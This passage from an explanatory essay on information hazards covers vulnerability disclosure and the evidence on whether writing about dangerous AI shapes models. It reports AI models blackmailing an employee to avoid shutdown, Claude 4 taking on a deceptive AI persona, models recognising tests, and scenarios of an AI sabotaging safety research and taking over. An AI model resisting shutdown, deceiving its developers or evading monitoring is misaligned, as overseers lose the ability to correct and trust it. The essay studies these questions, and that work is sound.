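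Neither study could detect cases where an attacker finds a flaw and keeps it secret, and these cases matter most. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this criticism of the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart accept that the overlap between two secret stockpiles might be higher than their figures, because the stockpiles' owners use similar techniques, or lower, because such groups rarely collect many flaws in the same target.

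Software makers' records also miss some duplicate discoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. The records can also omit duplicates found before a patch. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one.

### What the rates imply for publishing

If others find a fraction *y* of flaws each year, the chance *r* that they find a given flaw within five years is 1 − (1 − *y*)^5. RAND's yearly figure of 5.76 per cent gives 1 − 0.9424^5, or about 26 per cent. Publishing a flaw is better than keeping it secret only if the protective effect (*d*) is greater than 1 − *r*, so here the new defences would have to prevent more than about 74 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

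| Basis for the estimate | *r* over five years | *d* needed for publication to beat silence |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, yearly rate of 5.76% | 26% | 74% |
| RAND, survival estimate | about 50% | about 50% |
| Herr and colleagues, all software (12.7%) | 49% | 51% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android (21.9%) | 71% | 29% |

The first two rows come from the same study, yet one value of *r* is nearly twice the other. The first is a median of yearly rates, which varied a great deal, and it includes exploits whose status the team couldn't establish. For the second, Ablon and Bogart followed 127 exploits with reliable dates and estimated how long each flaw stayed secret, much as medical researchers estimate how long patients live. Half became public within 5.07 years. This survival estimate seems the better guide to a five-year question because it is based on tracking individual flaws over time.

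The last two rows are less reliable because they assume that the rate stays the same every year, while the makers' records mostly cover the months before a patch. Only 10 of Chrome's 195 duplicated flaws had their second report more than six months after the first. Flaws that nobody else finds quickly may tend to stay hidden, or Google may have patched most flaws by then.

With an *r* of about a half, an agency cannot assume that nobody else will find its flaw, and a researcher cannot say that attackers would certainly have found the same flaw anyway.

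Another argument for governments keeping flaws secret is that fixing one does little good if attackers can easily find a different one. Rescorla doubted, for a similar reason, that looking for flaws was worthwhile at all. Ablon and Bogart agree that disclosure protects people only modestly if another usable flaw usually exists. But a secret stock of flaws can be stolen. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Herr and colleagues note that a flaw the agency had kept secret made the WannaCry computer worm possible.

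### When the patch comes before the publicity

Coordinated disclosure changes the comparison because a patch exists before the public learns of the flaw. For the first 90 days, only the finder and the maker know about the flaw, though someone else may discover it. After that, the flaw is public, but many users have installed the patch.

Suppose that 90 per cent of computers have the patch when the details come out, and that this cuts the chance of a successful attack by 90 per cent. With RAND's 90-day figure, the total risk is about 0.0087*a* + 0.1*a*, or 0.11*a*, where *a* is again the chance of a successful attack on an undefended flaw. With silence, the risk would be about 0.5*a* over five years. Under full disclosure, it starts close to *a* and stays there until the patch arrives.

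Android is a harder test for coordinated disclosure, because Herr and colleagues found that 20.2 per cent of its flaws had a second finder within three months. At that rate, the total is about 0.3*a* with coordinated disclosure and 0.71*a* with silence, so coordinated disclosure is still much better.

Users who don't install a patch remain vulnerable, and attackers can see roughly where the flaw was by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Neither 2017 study timed attacks from the day of a patch, but Ablon and Bogart measured how long the private group took to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The median was 22 days, and almost a third took a week or less. If attackers who start from a patch are about as quick, most will have a working exploit before the customary 45 days are up.

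Some users take far longer than that to install a patch. Ablon and Bogart cite research on Conficker, another computer worm, which still infected nearly a million machines six years after a patch was available. They also note that most attacks use flaws that are already public. Publication harmed the users who had not installed the patch.

### What AI has changed

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company kept the model from the public and gave access to partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. By late May, according to Anthropic's first progress report, the model had found an estimated 23,019 flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read,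 and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

This was private sharing on a very large scale. It gives defenders a head start only while attackers lack a comparable tool, so its value depends on what attackers can find with other models.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested this on six flaws linked to Mythos. They gave three other models the right files but no description of the flaw, and allowed each model three attempts per flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, an older Claude model in 1, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none. This suggests the head start was real, although each attempt had tight limits on time and computing, and Anthropic had used a much larger search.

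A bigger test two months later suggested the opposite. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether small, cheap models could find 95 public flaws that their security company, AISLE, had discovered with its AI system. They again told the models which files to examine, and ran each model four times. The best model found 65 of the flaws (68 per cent). Three models together found 70, for a total of $66.

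The results conflict less than they seem to. All six flaws in the first test were in systems software written in C, a programming language in which mistakes are often subtle. In the AISLE test, the typical model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 31 per cent of those in C. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, 21 of the 95 flaws were found by every model and 11 were found by none. The value of *r* therefore varies widely between flaws, which a single figure for "software" doesn't show.

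Neither test measured *r*, because the testers told the models where to look. The tests come closer to measuring an attention hazard, since they show how much an attacker could do with a hint. Ablon and Bogart report that experienced exploit developers can find a flaw after hearing only that one exists in a certain piece of code. The AISLE result suggests that a cheap model can now do the same for many flaws, though the model also raises false or irrelevant alarms that somebody has to check.

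The best sign that *r* itself has risen comes from Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. In May 2026 its creator, Linus Torvalds, complained that the project's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes new project documentation saying that several researchers regularly report the same AI-found flaw, often on the same day. These researchers were reporting flaws, not exploiting them, but attackers can use many of the same tools.

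If *r* over five years has risen from 50 to 90 per cent for such flaws, publication needs to cut attacks by only 10 per cent to be safer than silence. But coordinated disclosure becomes less safe, because it relies on the flaw staying secret while the maker fixes it. If half of all flaws had a second finder within 90 days, the total risk in the earlier example would rise from 0.11*a* to 0.6*a*. Makers would then have to be given much less time before publication, or none. The Linux project has moved in this direction. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* describes a switch to a public system, with the private list dismissed as "a waste of time for everybody involved".

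Finding more flaws may not lead to proportionally more attacks. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that many flaws are useless to an attacker and a reliable attack on a well-protected device often needs several in combination. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a working method of breaking into an iPhone. AI may have raised *r* sharply for individual flaws but less for complete attacks.

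### More flaws than people can fix

Pesoli and colleagues argue that the hard part of security work is moving from finding flaws to fixing them. Somebody has to check each report, and making reports easier to produce can add to this work. Suppose that checking a report takes two hours and one report in ten is genuine. Each genuine flaw then takes 20 hours of checking to find. If easier searching produces more poor reports, so that only one in 50 is genuine, this rises to 100 hours, even if the reports take no effort to produce.

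Large organisations can cope with some of this. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported 271 flaws that Mythos had found for one version of the browser, and fixed 423 Firefox security flaws from all sources in April 2026. Many open-source projects have far fewer people than Mozilla. Anthropic's progress report also identified the bottleneck as human capacity to assess reports and produce patches.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic refused to release details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic can fairly reply that coordinated disclosure requires it to withhold details until software makers have had time to act. That doesn't answer his point about patches, because attackers who find an unpatched flaw can still exploit it.

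A backlog also undermines the deadline. If a team can fix 40 flaws in 90 days and receives 100, 60 of them become public without a patch when the deadline passes. Extending the deadline to 225 days would let the team fix them all if no more arrived, but it would also give attackers two and a half times as long to find the last ones. Sorting the flaws by severity and sending makers a tested patch with each report both help, but people still have to review each change.

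Rushing the changes is also dangerous. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes a run of failures that November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. The failures appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The American government said there was no sign that they were linked or that attackers had caused them.

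According to the report, organisations are rushing to patch flaws that AI has found, and the rush can itself cause faults. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on such patching, but Microsoft said AI had not caused its own outage. The evidence therefore supports an indirect link to AI in one case, but not a general explanation of the outages. It still shows a gap in the simple model, which counts the attacks a defence prevents but not the damage done by installing it in a hurry.

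### Flaws that nobody will patch

Ablon and Bogart call some flaws "immortal" because they are in products whose makers no longer issue updates. Factories and power systems often keep old software running for years, and many internet-connected household devices can't receive patches. Publication can still lead some owners to replace the equipment, but replacement is slow and expensive, so *d* is low. Coordinated disclosure doesn't help much either, because the deadline will pass without a patch.

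Most of the other dangers in this field have no quick patch either, and nobody can safely apply the software figures for *r* to them. Those figures come from many people searching the same code with similar tools, often for a reward. Far fewer people are searching for new ways to cause a pandemic, and no central office collects their duplicate findings.

The other difficulty is that the secret has to last until the defence is ready. Coordinated disclosure works because a competent maker can usually write a patch within 90 days, and RAND found that flaws rarely became public that quickly. If a defence takes ten years to build, the secret must be kept for that long, but in RAND's survival estimate about three-quarters of the exploits had become public after nine and a half years.

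## Warnings about dangerous AI: what models and builders took from them

Warnings about dangerous AI might change the AI itself, because companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, including stories and essays about AI turning on people. A warning about a software flaw, by contrast, can help an attacker but doesn't change the software. Experiments on whether AI warnings affect models have had conflicting results. The warnings may also have drawn some people into building powerful AI, but the evidence on this is mostly what the builders and journalists have said.

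### How a model could learn from stories about bad AI

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large body of text. Different speakers continue a sentence differently, so the model has to learn how a pirate, a tax lawyer and an AI each talk. In post-training, the developer uses example conversations and rewards for good answers to shape the model into a helpful assistant. If most AIs in the pretraining text lie and resist being switched off, a model that is told it is an AI may do the same. In 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what the model's developers and users intend.

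Unlike the depositors in Merton's bank run, a model may not need to believe anything, since learning the pattern could be enough.

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment that shows how this could work. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it combined these two facts and answered in German.

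Something similar seems to have happened by accident at Anthropic. The company had published transcripts from research on a deceptive AI, and during training its Claude 4 model sometimes took on that AI's persona. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

Turner notes that much of the misbehaviour researchers now see closely resembles what people predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may be looking only for what they expect, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour. Even Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical". Testing whether the text was responsible required training models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI.

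### Training models on different text about AI

Tice and colleagues did this with four small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with stories about other hostile non-human minds. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two models got ordinary text plus extra documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total and showed AIs misbehaving in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other. Other language models wrote these documents in styles such as news articles, research papers and film plots.

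The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held out the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents did not cover.

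The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. In the last column, all four models had the same post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
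| Added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The filtered model's results are good evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from warnings.

The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is weaker evidence, because it did not appear on the held-out questions and because, after post-training, the model with added text on misaligned AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to a lot of bad behaviour early in training may be easier to train out of it, in which case stories about bad AI could be useful.

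The timing seems to matter, though. When Tice and colleagues added the text on misaligned AI only in the last 9 per cent of the training before post-training, the model chose the bad option on 67 per cent of the covered questions and 60 per cent of the held-out ones. When they added it in a separate final stage, mixed equally with other text, the model did so on 74 and 68 per cent. After post-training, both models still chose the bad option on 42 or 43 per cent of the covered questions, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

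The model that scored 51 per cent also received this text in the last 9 per cent of training, after receiving ten times as much earlier. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for why more of the same text had a smaller effect. They lacked the resources to train each model several times, so chance differences between training runs may partly explain it.

Adding text on well-behaved AI had the largest effect. Those documents often described an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it, which is very close to what the questions test. Fiction did much worse. One set of stories consisted of old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. Tice and colleagues think that too much of the fiction may be plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply a story about everyday kindness to a dilemma about deceiving its developers.

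The questions also measure only which of two answers a model picks. The models were too small to test on long tasks that would have required them to carry out a deception.

### A larger model and text written by people

In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on documents about misaligned AI, another on documents about well-behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about subjects such as mathematics and coding, but left out safety training, which could have hidden the documents' effect.

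On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies came out in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In other chat tests, the model behaved at least as well after training on either kind of document as it did with neither. In tests where the model carried out tasks by itself, the three copies did about equally well on average, although in a blackmail test the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better than the one trained on documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made the subject of misalignment more prominent, which may have helped the model learn good behaviour later.

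Language models wrote the extra documents in both studies, but the worry is about essays and novels that people write. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing those in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They studied how training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as subtly harmful medical advice, makes it give malicious responses on unrelated subjects too. They found patterns of activity inside four models that could produce such responses, then searched a million web documents for the ones that triggered the patterns most strongly. Many were about villains, domination and coercion.

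After training on those documents, the models gave misaligned answers at most 4.6 per cent of the time, so they were not reliably malicious. In the case with the highest share, about a third of the answers were incoherent. Training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents raised the misaligned share to about 10 per cent, with far less incoherence. Random web pages treated in the same way had a smaller effect, so some of the misalignment came from the villains in the documents.

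This is mildly reassuring about human writing, but these models had already learned to hold conversations, and training them on web pages may just have disrupted that ability. Vetter and colleagues could not afford to test the documents during pretraining, when a model would normally be trained on them. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues therefore remains the best evidence on human writing.

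### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads a company's emails and learns that it is about to be shut down, and that an employee involved is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose such secrets. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for why Claude 4 did it:

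- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
- Training for other abilities had affected its conduct in some unintended way.
- Safety training had left a gap, so in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the gap between the training and the test was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, but the test gave it tools and a job. They suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would.

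In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used a different, randomly chosen name. Its safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude. The model still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to improve what the model fell back on. They trained it on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on made-up stories about AIs behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the gains from the constitution documents lasted through further training. Fiction helped here but not in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, perhaps because Kutasov and colleagues' models were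 more capable or because the stories explained their characters' reasons.

Stories about good AI might improve a model whatever had made it misbehave, so the improvement doesn't prove what caused the problem. Quite different remedies also worked. Training Claude on a small set of conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas helped as much as training it on 28 times as much text about situations like the test. Adding tools to the safety exercises also helped, even though the exercises didn't need them.

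This evidence fits the idea of a gap in safety training. It doesn't show that science fiction determined what Claude did in that gap, though Kutasov and colleagues call such fiction the most likely source of Claude's expectations. They didn't report a direct test, which would mean training a capable model without such fiction and seeing whether it still blackmails people.

Their case that training for other abilities wasn't to blame is also weak. They found that Claude's behaviour kept improving during a later stage of training, but the exercises in that stage all aimed at harmlessness, so the improvement doesn't rule out coding training as a cause.

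Blackmail might also just be a good tactic. A model trying to finish its work has a reason to avoid being shut down, even if its training data included no films about murderous computers. In one transcript, the model reasoned that being decommissioned would stop it from serving its goal, and decided to use the affair as leverage. It could have learned this tactic from a thriller or worked it out from its goal.

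### Whether people should write less about AI going wrong

Some critics told the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that its AI 2027 scenario could help cause the misalignment it described. The group's 2025 reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training matters much more than pretraining, and will matter even more as companies spend a larger share of their computing on it. It gives the example of Claude, which seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights even though most people who write on the internet care less about them.

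The group also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on documents saying that Claude often cheats at its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

Later experiments support this only in part. In OpenAI's experiment, the documents' effects mostly faded as training went on. But the model that Tice and colleagues trained on documents about well-behaved AI kept a 25-percentage-point lead over the ordinary model after identical post-training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with the same final training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on earlier.

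The most direct challenge comes from Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person comments reflecting a set of values into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Models that received the comments from the start made better choices in moral dilemmas than models that received them only near the end. The advantage grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one trained on more text. Tice and colleagues had found that adding good examples late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so the best timing is still unclear.

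The benefits shrank when Minder and colleagues used post-training that didn't match the character in the comments. The two stages therefore seem to work together, which makes it hard to say that either dominates. Post-training probably matters most in situations it covers, and it had not covered the blackmail test.

The AI Futures Project's argument that any one text is too small a share of the training data to have much effect is better supported. A 75,000-word book is roughly 100,000 tokens. At that rate, the text on misaligned AI that produced the rise from 45 to 51 per cent was equivalent to about 55,000 books, and it had no effect on the held-out questions. Even the experiments that added it late in training used the equivalent of about 5,000 books.

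This argument is weaker for text about a particular model. The transcripts that Claude 4 imitated must have been only a tiny part of its training text, but they described how an earlier Claude had behaved. A company that publishes research on its own model's deceptions has more reason to keep the transcripts out of later training than a novelist has to stop writing.

If the effect proves serious, the AI Futures Project wants developers to filter their training data. Turner also recommends changing the training. He doesn't want people who are pessimistic about AI to keep quiet, and he doubts that self-censorship could make a noticeable difference among trillions of tokens. Besides filtering, developers can add more good stories about AI, or label stories as good or bad so that the model learns which kind to follow.

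This seems right, because a few companies choose the training text, while silence would require every novelist, journalist and researcher to stop writing about dangerous AI. Silence would also make it harder for those companies to learn what they need to guard against.

Filtering makes most sense for details of how researchers test and monitor AI. According to Transformer, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that it was being tested less than 10 per cent of the time in some evaluations, while the later Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it more than 80 per cent of the time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this is probably because Sonnet 4.5 had encountered similar tests in training. Alek Westover of Redwood argues that a model without such information would have to work out for itself how to get round security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposed it. Such details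 are a data hazard in which the reader is a model, and tiered disclosure could reduce that hazard.

The AI Futures Project also argued in a post that self-fulfilling misalignment would be good news, because developers could then fix a model by giving it a million stories about good AI. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* reports that one of the people behind the post, who had thought he was joking, later helped fund about 5,000 such novels with a $5,000 grant.

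### Warnings that attracted builders

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to take superintelligent AI seriously, and he became known for warning that it could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai" (post reproduced in Smoking Robot).

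Altman had a reason to exaggerate. Yudkowsky had been accusing people like him of endangering humanity, and Altman could embarrass him effectively by saying he had helped to create what he feared. Smoking Robot presents the post as a retort.

Journalists give a similar account of DeepMind, the London company that Google later bought. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, writes that Yudkowsky helped introduce its founders to their first funder. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, a technology investor. Alton relies on Altman's own words for the claim about OpenAI.

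It is less clear that the warnings attracted them. According to Hagey, Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the "singularity", the point at which AI would transform the world, and became pessimistic later. Some of his influence on founders and funders may therefore have come from his earlier enthusiasm. An introduction to an investor can also help a company regardless of what the introducer thinks of the risks.

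Claims about other writers are weaker still. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* suggests that *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays forecasting very powerful AI within a few years, probably helped bring about Stargate, a huge American data-centre project launched at the White House. It argues that the essays made Republicans take AI more seriously, but cites no one involved in the decision. It also quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who says the blogger Scott Alexander influenced several leading AI companies. In one of his best-known essays, Alexander uses the demon Moloch to represent destructive competition, and Ngo suggests Alexander may have "summoned" Moloch by inspiring companies that now race each other.

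The warning about mirror bacteria discouraged would-be builders, whereas warnings about AI encouraged some, probably because the two technologies offer different benefits. Mirror bacteria seem to have few benefits that scientists can't get more safely, but people who warn about AI often say that it could cure diseases, make its owners rich or give one country power over the rest. Someone who believes those claims but thinks the danger is manageable has a strong reason to build AI. Even someone who thinks the danger is real may want to build it first, and more carefully, if they expect others to build it anyway.

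### Whether they would have built it anyway

The best argument that powerful AI didn't depend on these warnings is that large companies had other reasons to want it. In 2012 a neural network built at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google hired its creators the following year. Google had the money to pursue better AI and could use it to improve search, advertising and translation, whether or not anyone there had read Yudkowsky. Over 20 years, the chance that somebody would try to build very capable AI (*r*, with builders in place of attackers) was probably close to 1.

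Over a shorter period it may have been much lower. DeepMind was founded in 2010, before that contest, when few investors would pay for research on general intelligence. If Yudkowsky's help got the company started a few years sooner, it could also have brought forward later work, including that of rivals who didn't want to be left behind. The same question of timing applies to Al-Qaeda's biological programme.

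The warnings may also have changed who leads the field. Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries think it is better if AI companies' founders took the danger seriously from the start than if they had never thought about it. That is plausible, but more companies also mean more competition, which can push even a cautious founder to hurry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that powerful AI would have had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without any warnings, and that the warnings raised this to 12 per cent by speeding up its development. The warnings would still have reduced the risk overall if they also led to precautions that brought it below 10 per cent. Nobody has measured either effect. People who had read the same warnings as the builders started much of the research on making AI safe, so an estimate that counts only the warnings' effect on the companies would make them look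 worse than they were.

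## AI disaster scenarios: writing them down and estimating their probability

Anyone planning precautions against dangerous AI has to decide which dangers to prepare for, and most of those people discuss have never happened. Two groups worked on this problem in 2025. One described a single possible future in great detail, and the other asked whether anyone could describe a sure way for AI to kill everyone.

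### A forecast written as a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models, the race between the two countries tightens, and during 2027 the AI overtakes people at every mental task. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, and the AI builds a robot economy that can run without people, then kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and people keep control.

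*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Choosing the most likely event at every step would have made it too calm. If the chance of some extraordinary shock is 3 per cent each month, the best guess for any given month is that none will happen. But the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 per cent. A realistic story therefore needs some unlikely events, although the author will probably choose the wrong ones.

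This makes it hard to get a probability from the story. Lifland thought the AI's particular goals in the story had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. He also puts the chance that an AI that had taken over would kill everyone at under half. If those two details are independent, the chance of both coming true is at most one in ten, even if everything earlier in the story happens.

The authors learned from writing the story that they couldn't make the politics believable in a hopeful ending where making AI safe took much longer than a few months, though they tried for a while. Publishing so many specifics also let two outside critics find problems in the authors' model of when advanced AI would arrive, and the authors changed it.

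The story's specific predictions can also be checked against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters had expected slower progress from the start, wrote a year later that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality". The AI 2027 authors moved their own expected dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, most recently in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All these checks concern how fast AI improves, and none tests whether it would turn on people, which is what makes the story a catastrophe.

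Many readers took the title as a firm date. The authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought such AI was more likely than not to come later. In November 2025, they added a note saying so. They had also worried that readers would think them too confident if the story had only one ending.

### RAND's search for a certain extinction

RAND's report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, disease and deliberate damage to the climate. People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so it is hard to be sure of killing them all. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive.

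According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers concluded that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and that a pandemic was a more likely route to it than nuclear war or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who worked on the study, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than AI doom.

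The study is a useful corrective to the idea that a clever enough machine could easily kill everyone. But it doesn't show that the risk is small, because "conclusively" is such a demanding standard. A scenario with a one in twenty chance of killing everyone would not refute the hypothesis, yet few governments would ignore that risk. The study also examined only three routes, so it can't rule out others.

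The discussion under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* raises the separate objection that an AI already in control of people could make some of them act against the rest, and would be in no hurry. Events follow roughly this order in *AI 2027*, where the AI gains control first and the killing comes late and is easy because the AI already runs the economy. RAND's finding therefore applies best to an AI that has not yet taken control.

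If the researchers had found a scenario that refuted their hypothesis, they would have had strong reasons not to publish it. The public is therefore more likely to hear about such searches when they find nothing.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

Neither study produced an overall probability that a planner could use. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way of getting from stories to numbers. They borrow from an exercise for American insurers, who receive a detailed account of an imaginary terrorist attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and estimate how much they would have to pay out. The proposed version for AI has six steps:

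1. An organisation's writers produce a detailed account of one catastrophe, ideally including the decisions that could have prevented it.
2. Underwriters, whose job is to put a price on risk, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The organisation combines the two sets of estimates into a summary for decision-makers.
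5. It publishes the account and the estimates.
6. The writers start on another catastrophe.

The mathematics, which comes from insurance, treats catastrophes as sudden jumps in losses, separate from small losses that build up gradually. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and causes a loss of ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each round of writing moves one catastrophe from the third group to the second.

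An analyst who doesn't speculate will still notice some of the imagined catastrophes. If π is the chance of noticing one, λ its yearly rate and ξ its cost, the analyst underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. For example, a catastrophe that happens once in 200 years on average and costs $40 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. An analyst with a one in four chance of noticing it counts $50 million of that on average and misses $150 million. The analyst also underestimates the range of possible losses.

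This result is less impressive than it sounds, because it measures the analyst's shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not against the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' damage estimates but assume that these errors average zero. If frightening stories regularly push the estimates up, more stories will make the total worse.

The people who write disaster scenarios are kept apart from the underwriters who estimate their probability, partly so that writers' attachment to their own plots doesn't distort the estimates. This should help, because a writer wants the story to be gripping, whereas an underwriter can read about the end of the world and decide that it has almost no chance of happening. But the separation doesn't stop detail from making a story seem more likely. The forecasters in Istanbul who committed the conjunction fallacy had only read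 about the invasion of Poland, not written the story. Underwriters could guard against this by first estimating the probability of the broad danger, such as any AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and then giving the particular story a lower figure.

The insurance exercise is also only a partial precedent, because insurers mainly estimate what an attack would cost if it happened and aren't asked how likely it is. They have long experience pricing damaged buildings and lost business, but nobody has much experience estimating how often an AI will help someone attack a city.

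A very specific scenario, such as a bomb exploding on a particular street corner at eleven on a particular Tuesday, has almost no chance of happening exactly as written. It is useful only as an example of a wider class of events, and insurance underwriters have to price the whole class. How broadly to define that class is a matter of judgement, and the choice can easily change the estimate tenfold.

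Carpenter and colleagues would keep imagining disasters as long as the benefits of another round, including better estimates, ideas for prevention and options kept open, outweigh its drawbacks. They acknowledge that an organisation with a long list of imagined disasters may become overconfident and forget about the ones it hasn't imagined, much as the people with the shortened car chart did. They also assume in their basic model that one catastrophe doesn't make the next more likely, which is doubtful for attacks that people copy.

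### Chains and networks

Underwriters still need a way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares two methods, both of which break the event into parts that are easier to judge.

The scenario-based method, which Murray and colleagues set out in 2025, follows an attack from start to finish. Its users first use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how much AI changes each part, given how well it does on tests of relevant skills. The experts give ranges as well as single figures, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to show how uncertain the total is.

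The basic calculation is a chain of conditional probabilities, each giving the chance of one step if all the previous steps have happened. The example below uses invented figures for an attack on a hospital's computers.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | With AI and better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals try within a year | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| They get in, if they try | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| They avoid detection, if they get in | 50% | 75% | 25% |
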